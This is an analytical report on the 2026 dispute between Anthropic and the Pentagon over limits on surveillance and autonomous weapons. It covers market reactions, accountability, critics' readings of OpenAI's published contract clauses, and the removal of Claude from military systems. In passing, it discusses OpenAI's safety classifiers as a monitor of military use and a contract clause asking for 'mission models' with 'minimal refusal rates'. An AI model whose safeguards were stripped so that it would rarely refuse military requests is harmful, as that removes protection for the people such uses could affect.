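Consumers reacted to the Pentagon dispute within a day, according to estimates by the market research firm Sensor Tower. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US downloads of Claude rose by 37 percent on February 27 and by another 51 percent on February 28, roughly doubling over the two days. On February 28, as people learned of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, uninstalls of ChatGPT were almost four times as high as the day before, and one-star reviews rose even faster.

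The consumer reaction seems to have changed what OpenAI did, though pressure from its own employees may also have contributed. Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the Pentagon deal out and said he would amend it to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

The uninstall figure makes the reaction look larger than it was, because it compares one day with the day before and does not measure the share of users who left. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell by 13 percent that Saturday but were only about 2 percent below the previous week's level, so much of the drop was probably an ordinary weekend dip. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, also rose faster than usual, suggesting that the news drew some people to chatbots in general.

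The monthly figures are better evidence of a lasting change. The table shows Apptopia's estimates of how American daily users were divided among seven leading chatbot apps in early 2026, taken from its monthly *Gen AI Chatbots* reports (2026).

| Month | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% | about 25% |
| February | nearly 4% | 42% | 25% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% | about 25% |
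| April | 13.1% | 38.1% | about 25% |

Claude's share kept growing after the dispute was no longer front-page news, reaching roughly 17 percent in May. But ChatGPT's share had been falling since at least August 2025, when it was 57 percent, so OpenAI's contract can't have started the decline. ChatGPT also passed a billion monthly users worldwide in May 2026.

It is hard to say how much of Claude's growth came from the dispute. In February, Anthropic had run Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude rose from 42nd in Apple's App Store before the advertisements to first by the end of the month. Anthropic had also just released new tools for programmers and office workers. Apptopia attributes most of the rise to the product and Anthropic's marketing, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny."

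Credit card records from about 28 million American consumers complicate that explanation. In those records, new subscriptions grew fastest between the first news stories about the dispute in late January and Amodei's statement on February 26, according to BusinessGhana's *Claude subscriptions are rising*. But the advertisements ran in the same weeks, so the timing fits both explanations. By mid-May, about 75 percent more people were paying for Claude than in January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026).

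The dispute probably caused most of the jump on the last weekend of February and an unknown part of what followed. The two explanations can also work together, because people may try an app after reading about it in the news but keep it only if it is good. The share of users Claude lost each month was already falling well before the dispute began.

Most of Claude's new users did not give up ChatGPT. According to Apptopia, the share of Claude's mobile users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 percent in January to 65.8 percent in May. Paying customers were somewhat more likely to settle on one service. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed 2,439 Americans who were paying for both in December 2025. Six months later, 24.7 percent were paying only for Claude and 5 percent only for ChatGPT. These people were already paying for Claude before the dispute,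 though, and the firm warns that its data can't show why some of them dropped one of the services.

### Business customers and investors

Companies that had built products on Claude had much more to lose than someone downloading an app. Business customers who contacted Anthropic about the dispute expressed what Anthropic called "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about being associated with it. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* gives examples from the executives' sworn statements, which were filed with the lawsuit. The dispute had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. One customer paused a $15 million contract. A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million and said the "situation" with the Pentagon had made it unwilling to commit more.

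The larger figures were forecasts. Anthropic expected to lose more than $150 million a year in current and anticipated Pentagon business. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars." His estimate took into account how likely each customer was to interpret the government's actions as broadly as possible. He also expected investors to lose confidence and Anthropic to pay more to raise money.

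Anthropic had a strong incentive to make the damage sound severe, because it was asking a judge for emergency relief. Its revenue grew several times over by May, and in June it filed confidentially to sell shares to the public at a valuation approaching $965 billion, according to The Next Web. This growth shows that investors did not abandon a company in a public fight with the government. But Judge Lin had suspended the government's measures less than three weeks after the executives made their forecasts, so the growth can't show what would have happened if the ban had stayed in force.

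By a rough calculation, public sympathy could make up for Anthropic's loss of a military contract but not for the loss of many business customers. At Claude's lowest subscription price of $20 a month, the company would need 625,000 new subscribers, each staying for a year, to replace $150 million. It could plausibly have found that many. To replace $2 billion, it would need more than eight million. Estimates of Claude's total consumer users that spring ranged from 18 million to 30 million, and most of them were not paying.

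Consumers mostly liked Anthropic's refusal, while businesses worried about the government's response to it. If the contract had ended quietly, businesses would have had much less to worry about, but Anthropic would have missed the surge in downloads.

### Rivals

An agency can risk a public break with one developer if another developer is ready to step in. In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy writes that OpenAI announced its own contract within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and claimed to have secured every limit Anthropic had wanted. If OpenAI had declined, the Pentagon would still have had xAI, but with fewer options it might have been more willing to compromise.

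OpenAI signed a contract first and was publicly blamed for it. Google expanded its Pentagon work over the next few weeks with far less public criticism, and Gemini's share of daily users held steady. A developer that wants military business without controversy therefore has good reason to let a competitor sign first.

Rivals also have a reason to support a developer that refuses, since they may be next. Altman called the exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision," even though his company had gained from it. In the first days after the exclusion, Duffy criticized large contractors and investors, including Boeing, Lockheed and Amazon, for saying almost nothing publicly. Later in March, four technology trade associations filed a brief on Anthropic's side, according to the docket compiled by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. An association can voice its members' fears without any member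 having to criticize an important customer by name.

### Making an example of a supplier

More than a week before the deadline, a senior defense official told Axios that removing Claude would be a nuisance and that the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this." The remark, which Duffy quotes, may have been plain anger, but other suppliers could also read it as a warning because the official made it to a news outlet. Judge Lin concluded, as part of her finding of retaliation, that the government wanted to make a public example of the company.

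An agency that punishes one company publicly may influence many others with little extra effort. The best measurement of this effect comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces it had fined for serious violations. It generally publicized only fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces fined slightly more or slightly less than the cutoff were probably similar, but OSHA was far more likely to publicize those above it. Johnson could therefore compare what happened afterward at other workplaces near each group.

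After an OSHA press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). A typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. His 2022 slides show smaller improvements up to 50 kilometers away, and larger ones in places with strong local newspapers. Workers also suffered fewer injuries.

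Employers improved only where labor unions were strong. Johnson's explanation is that workers can use bad publicity against their employer, but only if they have enough power to press the argument. His results therefore reflect pressure from employees as much as employers' fear of embarrassment.

This makes the comparison with AI developers less encouraging for the Pentagon. OSHA's publicity worked because workers also wanted safer workplaces, whereas many employees at Google and OpenAI sided with Anthropic when the Pentagon was punishing it. If Johnson's explanation also holds for AI developers, a public punishment could make their employees more determined to resist the government's terms. OSHA was also publicizing violations of existing rules, so other employers knew how to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic had refused a contract term, and the Pentagon had cleared it for classified work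 while the disputed limits were in force, so other suppliers had to guess which part of Anthropic's behavior had led to the penalty.

The trade associations told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that their members feared treatment similar to Anthropic's without any prior "findings or process." But it is hard to show that fear changed what the other developers signed. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and if that was true, those suppliers did not need to be deterred from raising them.

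OpenAI's behavior suggests a narrower lesson. Days after the Pentagon punished Anthropic, Altman was openly planning to add a limit on domestic surveillance to OpenAI's contract, but he did not threaten to withdraw. A supplier watching both companies might conclude that it can ask for limits if it signs first and doesn't refuse publicly. If suppliers draw that conclusion, Anthropic's punishment will have made future disputes more private without necessarily making developers more willing to give in.

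### What officials gain and lose

An elected official can gain more from a public fight with a developer than from the contract. In his post of February 27, the president attacked Anthropic's politics and said little about software, which suggests he was addressing his supporters more than the Pentagon's buyers. An official whose superiors admire toughness has a similar incentive. That incentive would be strongest where other developers can supply nearly the same product, since the agency then loses little by alienating one developer.

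Attention from Congress has the opposite effect, at least in principle. Four senators, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee and the main defense appropriators from both parties, wrote to the Pentagon and Anthropic to urge them to keep negotiating. Duffy calls the letter thoughtful but notes that it arrived as the talks were about to end, and that the Senate could have held hearings or written legislation. The senators would probably not have written if the dispute had stayed private, but their letter gave Hegseth little reason to change course.

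Officials also dislike being seen backing down, but they have ways to hide it. Hegseth publicly called his decision final, while Michael kept making concessions in private. Once Mythos appeared, other agencies could work with Anthropic without the Pentagon formally changing its position. Officials seem to have kept making concessions despite the publicity, but to have been more careful about where they made them.

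The government's reputation as a customer may suffer more slowly. In their brief, the trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among companies that had used Claude in products for the government. Duffy argues that the designation made American AI riskier for defense contractors to use than Chinese models, because the government had not designated any Chinese AI company. A sensible supplier would respond by charging more or by avoiding dependence on any one agency.

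So far the large companies have kept signing contracts with the Pentagon. Start-ups that stay away are harder to count, because deciding not to bid leaves no record. Officials who publicly punish a supplier to deter others see the benefits while they are in office, but their successors may have to pay the resulting higher prices.

### Principle or display

A developer acts on principle if it would keep a limit even without a reward. Public controversy is a poor way to reward principle, because the public can see a refusal but can seldom see the contract or how the military uses the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they ruled out mass domestic surveillance, yet consumers punished OpenAI and rewarded Anthropic. Consumers may have been right to trust Anthropic's terms more, but few can have compared the two companies' clauses. Google also worked with the Pentagon, and Gemini's daily users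 in the United States still rose by 13 percent between January and May. Consumers seem to have responded more to which company was in the headlines than to military work itself.

A developer's conduct before a dispute becomes public is better evidence of its motives. Amodei defended the same two limits in private emails in December and mid-January, before the first news reports of the dispute, and nothing indicates that he expected outsiders to read them. This is evidence that he acted on principle. Anthropic had also quietly agreed in the autumn to drop most of its other restrictions. This suggests that it cared more about the two it kept, but its reasons could have been moral or commercial.

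The risk a developer accepts is also evidence of its motives. Amodei knew about Hegseth's threats when he refused on February 26, and he could not have known that Claude would top the App Store two days later. Refusing would have been a reckless gamble for a company that wanted only public approval. However, he had reason to fear his own employees' reaction if he signed, so even a purely commercial company might have refused.

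The subject of a limit may reveal little about a company's motives. Anthropic's surveillance ban protected Americans, while its policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. A company might set the same limit to please American consumers or because it believed democratic governments need foreign intelligence but should not spy on their own citizens.

Public commitments are tested more severely after attention fades. Google kept its weapons pledge for years after the Maven protests had faded, which suggests the pledge was more than publicity, but gave it up when competition for AI work increased. Anthropic has not yet faced an equivalent choice in private. If it settles with the Pentagon after the appeals court in Washington acts on its petition, outsiders could judge how much of Amodei's position survived by comparing the new contract with the guardrails he proposed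 in January, but only if the two sides published the clauses.

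## Accountability and the case for openness

Publishing a contract clause would let outsiders compare it with a company's promises, but nobody would have to answer their questions about it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens distinguishes such openness from accountability, which he defines as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be one person, such as a minister or a journalist, or an institution, such as a parliament or a court. The consequences can be informal, such as a damaged reputation, and the possibility of facing them is enough.

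This definition excludes several things often called accountability. Transparency alone does not qualify, because publishing information does not oblige anyone to examine it. Neither does a statement that its author was free to withhold or word at will. Bovens also treats accountability as retrospective, so a public argument over an unsigned contract counts as participation in a decision rather than accountability. After the parties sign, someone may have to account for the result.

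### Who owes an account to whom

When a developer and the Pentagon disagree about surveillance or weapons, each has to answer to several forums with very different powers.

| Who answers | To whom | What the forum can do |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Congress | Question officials, cut funding, change the law |
| The Pentagon | The courts | Cancel an unlawful decision, if someone with standing sues |
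| The Pentagon | Its inspector general | Read records, question staff and report the findings |
| The Pentagon | The developer | End the contract if it discovers a breach |
| The developer | The Pentagon | End the contract or exclude the company |
| The developer | Its directors and investors | Replace managers or withdraw money |
| The developer | Employees and customers | Leave, though they can't make the company explain itself |

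Voters can hold the Pentagon accountable through the president and Congress, but they have no similar channel for holding a developer accountable. A civilian abroad whom a model helps to identify as a target has no such channel for either.

Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders can't work out who contributed what to a decision. Suppose a model wrongly flags an American as a security threat. The developer trained the model, another company may have run the platform, an analyst wrote the prompt and an officer acted on the answer. Each can blame someone else. Anyone who has read the contract at least knows who had promised to prevent the mistake, which is a good reason to publish the terms even if the operation stays secret.

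### The argument in four premises

The argument for conducting these disputes openly runs as follows:

1. Limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons are a public matter.
2. Neither the developer's interests nor the agency's match the public's.
3. Cleared overseers cannot correct this mismatch by themselves.
4. Publicity can correct it.

Few people dispute that the limits are a public matter. In February 2026, an AI safety nonprofit, the watchdog Common Cause and the libertarian student group Young Americans for Liberty jointly asked Congress to examine the Anthropic dispute, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026). The Pentagon objects to letting private companies control how the military operates, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), and that objection also rests on the premise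 that the decision belongs to the public's representatives.

But officials settle many public matters in private. When a rule concerns everyone, there is a strong reason to publish it and a weaker one to publish each draft.

### Companies as a check on the state

There would be less need for outside scrutiny if developers could be trusted to defend the public. The best-known case for relying on companies is *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) by Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer. He argues that companies such as Apple, Google and Facebook constrain government surveillance because they stand between the government and people's data. They have financial and ideological reasons to resist, and they can do so by insisting on proper procedure and going to court, designing products that are harder to spy on, or rallying legislators and the public. They also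 expose surveillance agencies to more scrutiny from Congress, the courts and other parts of the executive.

Rozenshtein thinks only some of this resistance is good for democracy. In his view, companies strengthen public control when they mobilize opinion and bring in other branches of government, but weaken it when they unilaterally change their technology so that officials can't use powers the law gives them.

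*Cooperation or Resistance?* (2018), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, objects that the same companies also cooperate with the government, sometimes far beyond what the law requires. During the Second World War, Western Union gave intelligence agencies copies of all international cables under an informal agreement. The company kept doing so for thirty years after the war, with no legal basis, until a Senate investigation exposed the arrangement. It began cooperating informally again after September 11, 2001. AT&T joined an NSA surveillance program within days of its start in October 2001, but Congress did not authorize the program until 2008.

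Companies may have mixed motives even when they resist the government. In January 2006 Google refused a government subpoena for its users' search queries, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Days later Google launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected it had refused the subpoena to improve its reputation for privacy. Rozenshtein himself warned that the market does not push companies precisely enough toward what the public wants.

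Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, made a related case for companies whose staff hold clearances. In *Can Tech Companies and Local Governments Mitigate Abuses of Government Secrecy?* (Deeks, 2020), she calls such companies "secrecy surrogates" for the public. The government needs their information and cooperation, so they can question what officials tell them without leaking anything.

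Deeks limits the claim to threats that would hurt the surrogate if nobody dealt with them, such as a cyberattack on its own customers. That excludes most of what Anthropic and the Pentagon argued about. A developer suffers no direct harm if an analyst uses its model to search Americans' location records, so it would object only on principle or because it expects employees and customers to find out. Anthropic did object, which hurt it considerably, but the Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. The public therefore can't rely on developers to object, though it can benefit when they do.

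The agency's interests are closer to the public's, since its leaders answer to an elected president. But it also benefits from having as few limits as possible, and its own lawyers usually interpret the ones it has.

### What cleared overseers can and can't do

Deeks is more pessimistic about the official overseers. *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020) argues that congressional committees, courts and leakers provide only limited checks on the misuse of secrecy. *The Double Black Box* (2025) adds that AI makes the problem worse. National security decisions are already a black box to the public because they are secret. AI puts a second box inside the first, because even someone with a clearance may be unable to tell how a system reached its conclusion.

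Faiza Patel, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, writes in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that Deeks expects government lawyers to have trouble tracing the data behind a model, especially when a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know that an intelligence report relied on AI, or why an autonomous weapon failed, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. Many in both parties also see AI as the key to competition with China, and so are reluctant to question its use. In *Business of Military AI*, the Brennan Center doubts that the Pentagon has enough data on its suppliers' proprietary systems to monitor how well they perform.

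The second box matters less in a dispute over terms than in one over conduct. A senator can read a ban on mass surveillance and ask why the Pentagon rejected it without understanding how Claude works, but she would have to understand much more to judge whether the Pentagon had obeyed the ban. Secret oversight is therefore best suited to disputes that arise while the parties are still writing the contract, provided that someone tells the overseers about the dispute. The military exclusion statute requires notice to congressional committees only when the Pentagon excludes a supplier, and nobody has reported that the intelligence committees knew about the NSA's requests to pause research.

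An overseer who knows about a secret program may still be unable to act. At a Senate hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir," and then "Not wittingly." The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) recounts the exchange and notes that documents from Edward Snowden proved the answer false a few months later. Wyden sat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, but he could not publicly explain what was wrong with the answer without revealing classified information. He had access and could ask questions, but he had no way to impose consequences while the program stayed secret.

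There is also good evidence that secret oversight can work. The inspector general who investigated the FBI's search for a way into the San Bernardino iPhone found facts that had not emerged in Apple's public lawsuit. *Secret Reason-Giving* (Deeks, 2019) argues that officials who must give reasons to one another in secret make better decisions and face some constraint. Overseers with security clearances are therefore useful, but they are weakest when legislators don't want to look or can't act on what they learn.

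Deeks proposes a statute that would limit high-risk uses of AI in national security and require the executive to notify Congress of certain decisions. Patel doubts that existing notification laws would transfer easily to AI, because they were written for separate events, such as a covert operation. An AI system that supports battlefield command may run all day, and Congress would have to decide which of its thousands of outputs the executive must report.

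### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is the best test of whether publicity can do what overseers can't, because the company released part of the text and critics examined it almost word by word. The agreement covers classified systems. OpenAI reached it on February 27, 2026, and described it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026). The company named three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

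The published clauses were looser than the red lines. They allowed the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". They barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. On surveillance, they required the handling of private information to comply with the Fourth Amendment and several named laws and orders, and they prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information.

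In addition to the contract clauses, OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It also said it would operate its own safety system, including classifiers (programs that detect particular kinds of use), and that engineers with security clearances would assist the government. These measures could matter more than the wording of the clauses, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms.

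On the page, OpenAI also addressed what would happen if the Pentagon changed its policies, saying that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by date, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The directive also leaves room for interpretation, because it calls for "appropriate" human judgment over the use of force but, as Patel points out, gives no guidance on what is appropriate.

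OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Duffy found this remarkable because Anthropic had also assumed it was free to walk away.

### What critics found, and what changed

The critics focused on purchased data, the issue over which Anthropic's talks had failed. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, told a user on X that the Pentagon had "no legal authority" to obtain or analyze commercially available data at scale. But a declassified 2022 report from the intelligence director's office described the Pentagon and other agencies collecting such data. In 2021 the Pentagon had told Wyden that lawyers for one of its intelligence agencies had approved the purchase of Americans' location records. Mulligan's mistake mattered because, if the Pentagon considered these purchases lawful, a clause requiring it to follow the law would not stop it from analyzing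 the data with OpenAI's models.

On March 2, three days after the deal, OpenAI published two additional sentences. The first says that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The second says that the Pentagon understands this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service. Altman conceded that the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy." Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had approached the Pentagon about the changes, and that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

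Critics welcomed the mention of purchased data but distrusted qualifiers such as "deliberate". EFF called such terms "weasel words", because the government has long maintained that it collects Americans' communications only incidentally while watching foreigners. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were American, the military acquired the movements of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking.

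Laperruque also asked what "surveillance" means. The government has argued for more than a decade that the word covers collecting data but not searching data it already holds. Under that reading, an analyst could use OpenAI's model to build a profile of an American from a database the Pentagon had already bought. The clause mentions the "use" of purchased data, which supports OpenAI's broader reading, so it could reasonably be read either way.

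The amendment still improved the agreement. The original text did not mention purchased data. An official who now wants to use such data against a named American has to explain why the clause doesn't apply. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the original wording had left legitimate questions unanswered and the update addressed them. He added that people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

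### What outsiders still can't verify

| Subject | Published February 28 | Added March 2 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Compliance with named laws; no "unconstrained monitoring" | No "intentional" surveillance or "deliberate" tracking, including with purchased data | Whether searching data the Pentagon already holds counts |
| Intelligence agencies | No exclusion | The Pentagon "affirmed" that they won't use the service | Whether the contract contains this promise |
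| Autonomous weapons | No independent direction where existing rules require human control | Nothing | Whether the limit would survive a change in Pentagon policy |
| The model's safeguards | OpenAI keeps control of its safety system | Nothing | What the contract requires of special national security models |

OpenAI has not released the full contract. Mulligan first promised a fuller explanation of the relevant terms, then wrote that she did not agree that she was "obligated to share contract language". Even the exclusion of the NSA is uncertain. According to OpenAI's page, serving intelligence agencies would require a new agreement, while Altman wrote that it would require a "follow-on modification" to the existing one, which sounds easier to arrange. Brad Carson, a former Army general counsel, doubted that the contract contained the exclusion at all. He is not neutral, since he co-founded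 a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could have settled the question by releasing the clause.

Routine disclosure rules don't fill the gap. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* that the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which do not have to appear in the government's public spending database.

A Freedom of Information Act lawsuit eventually produced more of the paperwork. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported in September on a version of the contract under which OpenAI would deliver "mission models" with "minimal refusal rates". This wording could be fairly innocent, because an army has little use for a model that refuses every question about weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thought it probably meant few safeguards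 or none. If OpenAI had agreed to the clause, it would have been hard to reconcile with the company's February statement that it would not remove key technical safeguards.

OpenAI said that the document was an earlier draft and that it had rejected the language. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, told The Intercept a few hours later to disregard that, and days afterward said it was not the final version. The Pentagon then said that no active contract contains the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was labeled a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI agreed on February 6 to some version of this contract update.

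OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since drafts do get misfiled and the Pentagon now supports the company's account. But outsiders can't confirm it, because the government blacked out all the text under the same heading in the version signed on February 27.

### How much did publicity correct?

Publicity led OpenAI to fix a real gap within three days, probably faster than any committee or court could have. But it worked only on what OpenAI had chosen to disclose. Outsiders could not object in March to the section on mission models because they did not know about it. OpenAI's summary of the amendment was also stronger than the text. The summary said the tools "will not be used" for domestic surveillance but omitted the clause's word "intentionally", so anyone who read only the summary would have misunderstood the contract.

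The episode fell well short of accountability as Bovens defines it. OpenAI explained itself voluntarily, partly by answering questions it had written itself. Journalists and X users asked better questions, but the company could ignore them. Only OpenAI faced consequences, when customers left. The Pentagon, which will decide how to use the model, did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment in March. It answered in September because a lawsuit had obliged it to produce records, and it never explained how the disputed document came to be released.

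Publicity also does little to show how the Pentagon behaves once the contract is in force. OpenAI says its classifiers let it verify that nobody crosses the red lines, but neither customers nor critics can inspect the classifiers or see what the Pentagon asks the model to do. The public depends on someone with a clearance to check. Patel gives an example of cleared review and publicity working together. Congress required the executive to review important opinions of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for release, and the public has learned from the redacted versions how some surveillance programs work and whether agencies followed the court's orders. In those cases, a judge had examined classified evidence before the public read about it, so readers did not have to rely on one party's summary.

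### Who should set the limits?

The most important objection to Anthropic's public stand is that elected government should decide how the military uses AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares a developer's limits to Lockheed Martin selling the military an F-35 and then choosing its missions. He accepts that a company may refuse to sell, and that the Pentagon may then buy elsewhere. He asks readers who sympathize with Anthropic to imagine a president in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to help process asylum claims. He argues that this president should be able to drop the supplier, and that the same principle applies to the current president.

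A company's refusal can't bind the government, as Rozenshtein predicted in February. By May, the eight suppliers on the Pentagon's classified networks had agreed to "lawful operational use", according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"*. Only a law would apply to all the suppliers and to the next administration.

This is a strong objection to company control, but it supports openness more than secrecy. If Amodei and Michael had quietly agreed on surveillance terms in January, a chief executive and an unelected official would have set the rules without voters knowing. Rozenshtein's own standard from 2018 is that a company helps democracy when it rallies public opinion and harms it when it designs its products to block lawful powers. Anthropic's public refusal was partly an appeal to public opinion. The classifiers in OpenAI's safety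 system might block a use that the law allows, and few people outside the company and the Pentagon would know. Rozenshtein told The Intercept that only releasing the contract could clarify what OpenAI had agreed to.

The objection applies more strongly to the audience that publicity reaches. The people who pushed OpenAI to change a military contract were mostly its customers, its employees and users of X, who were also unelected. They cared about surveillance of Americans, and the amendment dealt only with that. The clause on autonomous weapons, which mainly affects people abroad, did not change. A legislature could weigh both issues, and in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro, an analyst at the think tank, argues that such limits belong in law and oversight. Congress could do this only if it knew what the Pentagon and the developers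 were agreeing to, and in February 2026 most of its members knew only what newspapers had reported.

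## Stability and the case for closed doors

Some of the legislators who wanted a say in the Anthropic dispute also thought it should have been kept out of the press. On February 26, 2026, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, asked, "Why in the hell are we having this discussion in public?" He thought the conversation belonged in a boardroom or the secretary's office, according to Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic cannot in good conscience accede to Pentagon's demands, CEO says* reports that he also called the Pentagon's conduct unprofessional. He said Congress should weigh in on any tool capable of mass surveillance, so he seems to have wanted the dispute handled privately but with congressional oversight.

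People who prefer to settle these disputes privately often appeal to stability, which can mean several things. Service is stable if soldiers and analysts can keep using a system they depend on. A relationship is stable if the developer and the agency keep cooperating, including on problems that no contract mentions. Rules are stable if they still apply after the people who negotiated them have left.

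One kind of stability can survive without the others. The military went on using Claude in the war with Iran after Hegseth had announced a break with Anthropic. Two organizations can also stay on excellent terms because one drops a rule whenever the other objects.

### The argument and its supporters

Anyone who claims that closed doors bring stability in all these senses has to establish four things:

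1. Interrupting an AI system that the military relies on is dangerous.
2. A public dispute makes an interruption more likely.
3. Private talks produce agreement more often than public ones.
4. Agreements reached privately last.

Several senators acted on parts of this argument without stating it. The leaders of the Armed Services Committee and the main defense appropriators sent a private letter urging both sides to settle. They also asked the Pentagon to extend its deadline, which it did not do, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). One of the signers, the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker, told reporters that he expected a settlement and that the Pentagon had other sources if Anthropic refused.

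Other senators wanted negotiations but did not ask for them to be private. Chris Van Hollen and Ed Markey wrote to Hegseth, telling him to drop his threats and negotiate in good faith with all his AI contractors (Office of Sen. Van Hollen, *Senators Van Hollen, Markey Demand Hegseth Stop Pressure Campaign Against Anthropic*). Elissa Slotkin blamed Congress for never setting clear limits on AI in lethal weapons.

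Legislators were also short of information. Republican senators withheld judgment on the designation, saying they were waiting to learn more, according to NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry*. On March 25 Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and five colleagues asked six AI companies what rules governed the Pentagon's use of their technology (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). If a senator with his access had to ask the companies, the Pentagon had probably not told its overseers much, though Warner may have wanted the answers on the public record.

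Research on bargaining gives some support to the claim that private talks reach agreement more often than public ones, mainly when the people watching doubt the negotiator who represents them. The Pentagon dispute provides little evidence either way, since Michael's largest known concession came six days after Amodei's public refusal.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Both sides accepted that a sudden interruption would be dangerous. Hegseth allowed up to six months for what he called a "seamless transition." Amodei said on March 5 that his top priority was to keep troops from losing important tools during major combat (The Washington Times, 2026). CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the military used Claude mainly to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, and that the removal order extended to systems for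 nuclear weapons, missile defense and cyber warfare.

The Pentagon did not start asking large contractors how much they relied on Claude until February 25, two days before its deadline for Anthropic. Its own deadline for removing the model then slipped twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Order | Date of order | Claude to be gone by |
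|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's announcement (six months) | February 27 | August 27 |
| First memorandum from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies (180 days) | March 6 | September 2 |
| Davies's second memorandum (180 days) | April 2 | September 29 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory's notice to its own contractors | July 9 | September 1 |

Davies's two memoranda are almost identical, but the second no longer calls Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk." She dated the second a week after Judge Lin's injunction, which was about to take effect and probably explains the change. The injunction let the Pentagon switch suppliers by lawful means, so the removal continued.

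In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff and contractors for *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (Air Force Times, 2026). One official said people were using Excel for some tasks they had previously given to Claude, such as searching large datasets. Developers stood to lose the software agents they had built. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven Smart Systems, the targeting and intelligence platform it sells to the military. Joe Saunders, the head of a government contractor, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff deliberately worked slowly, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay in case the two sides resolved their dispute.

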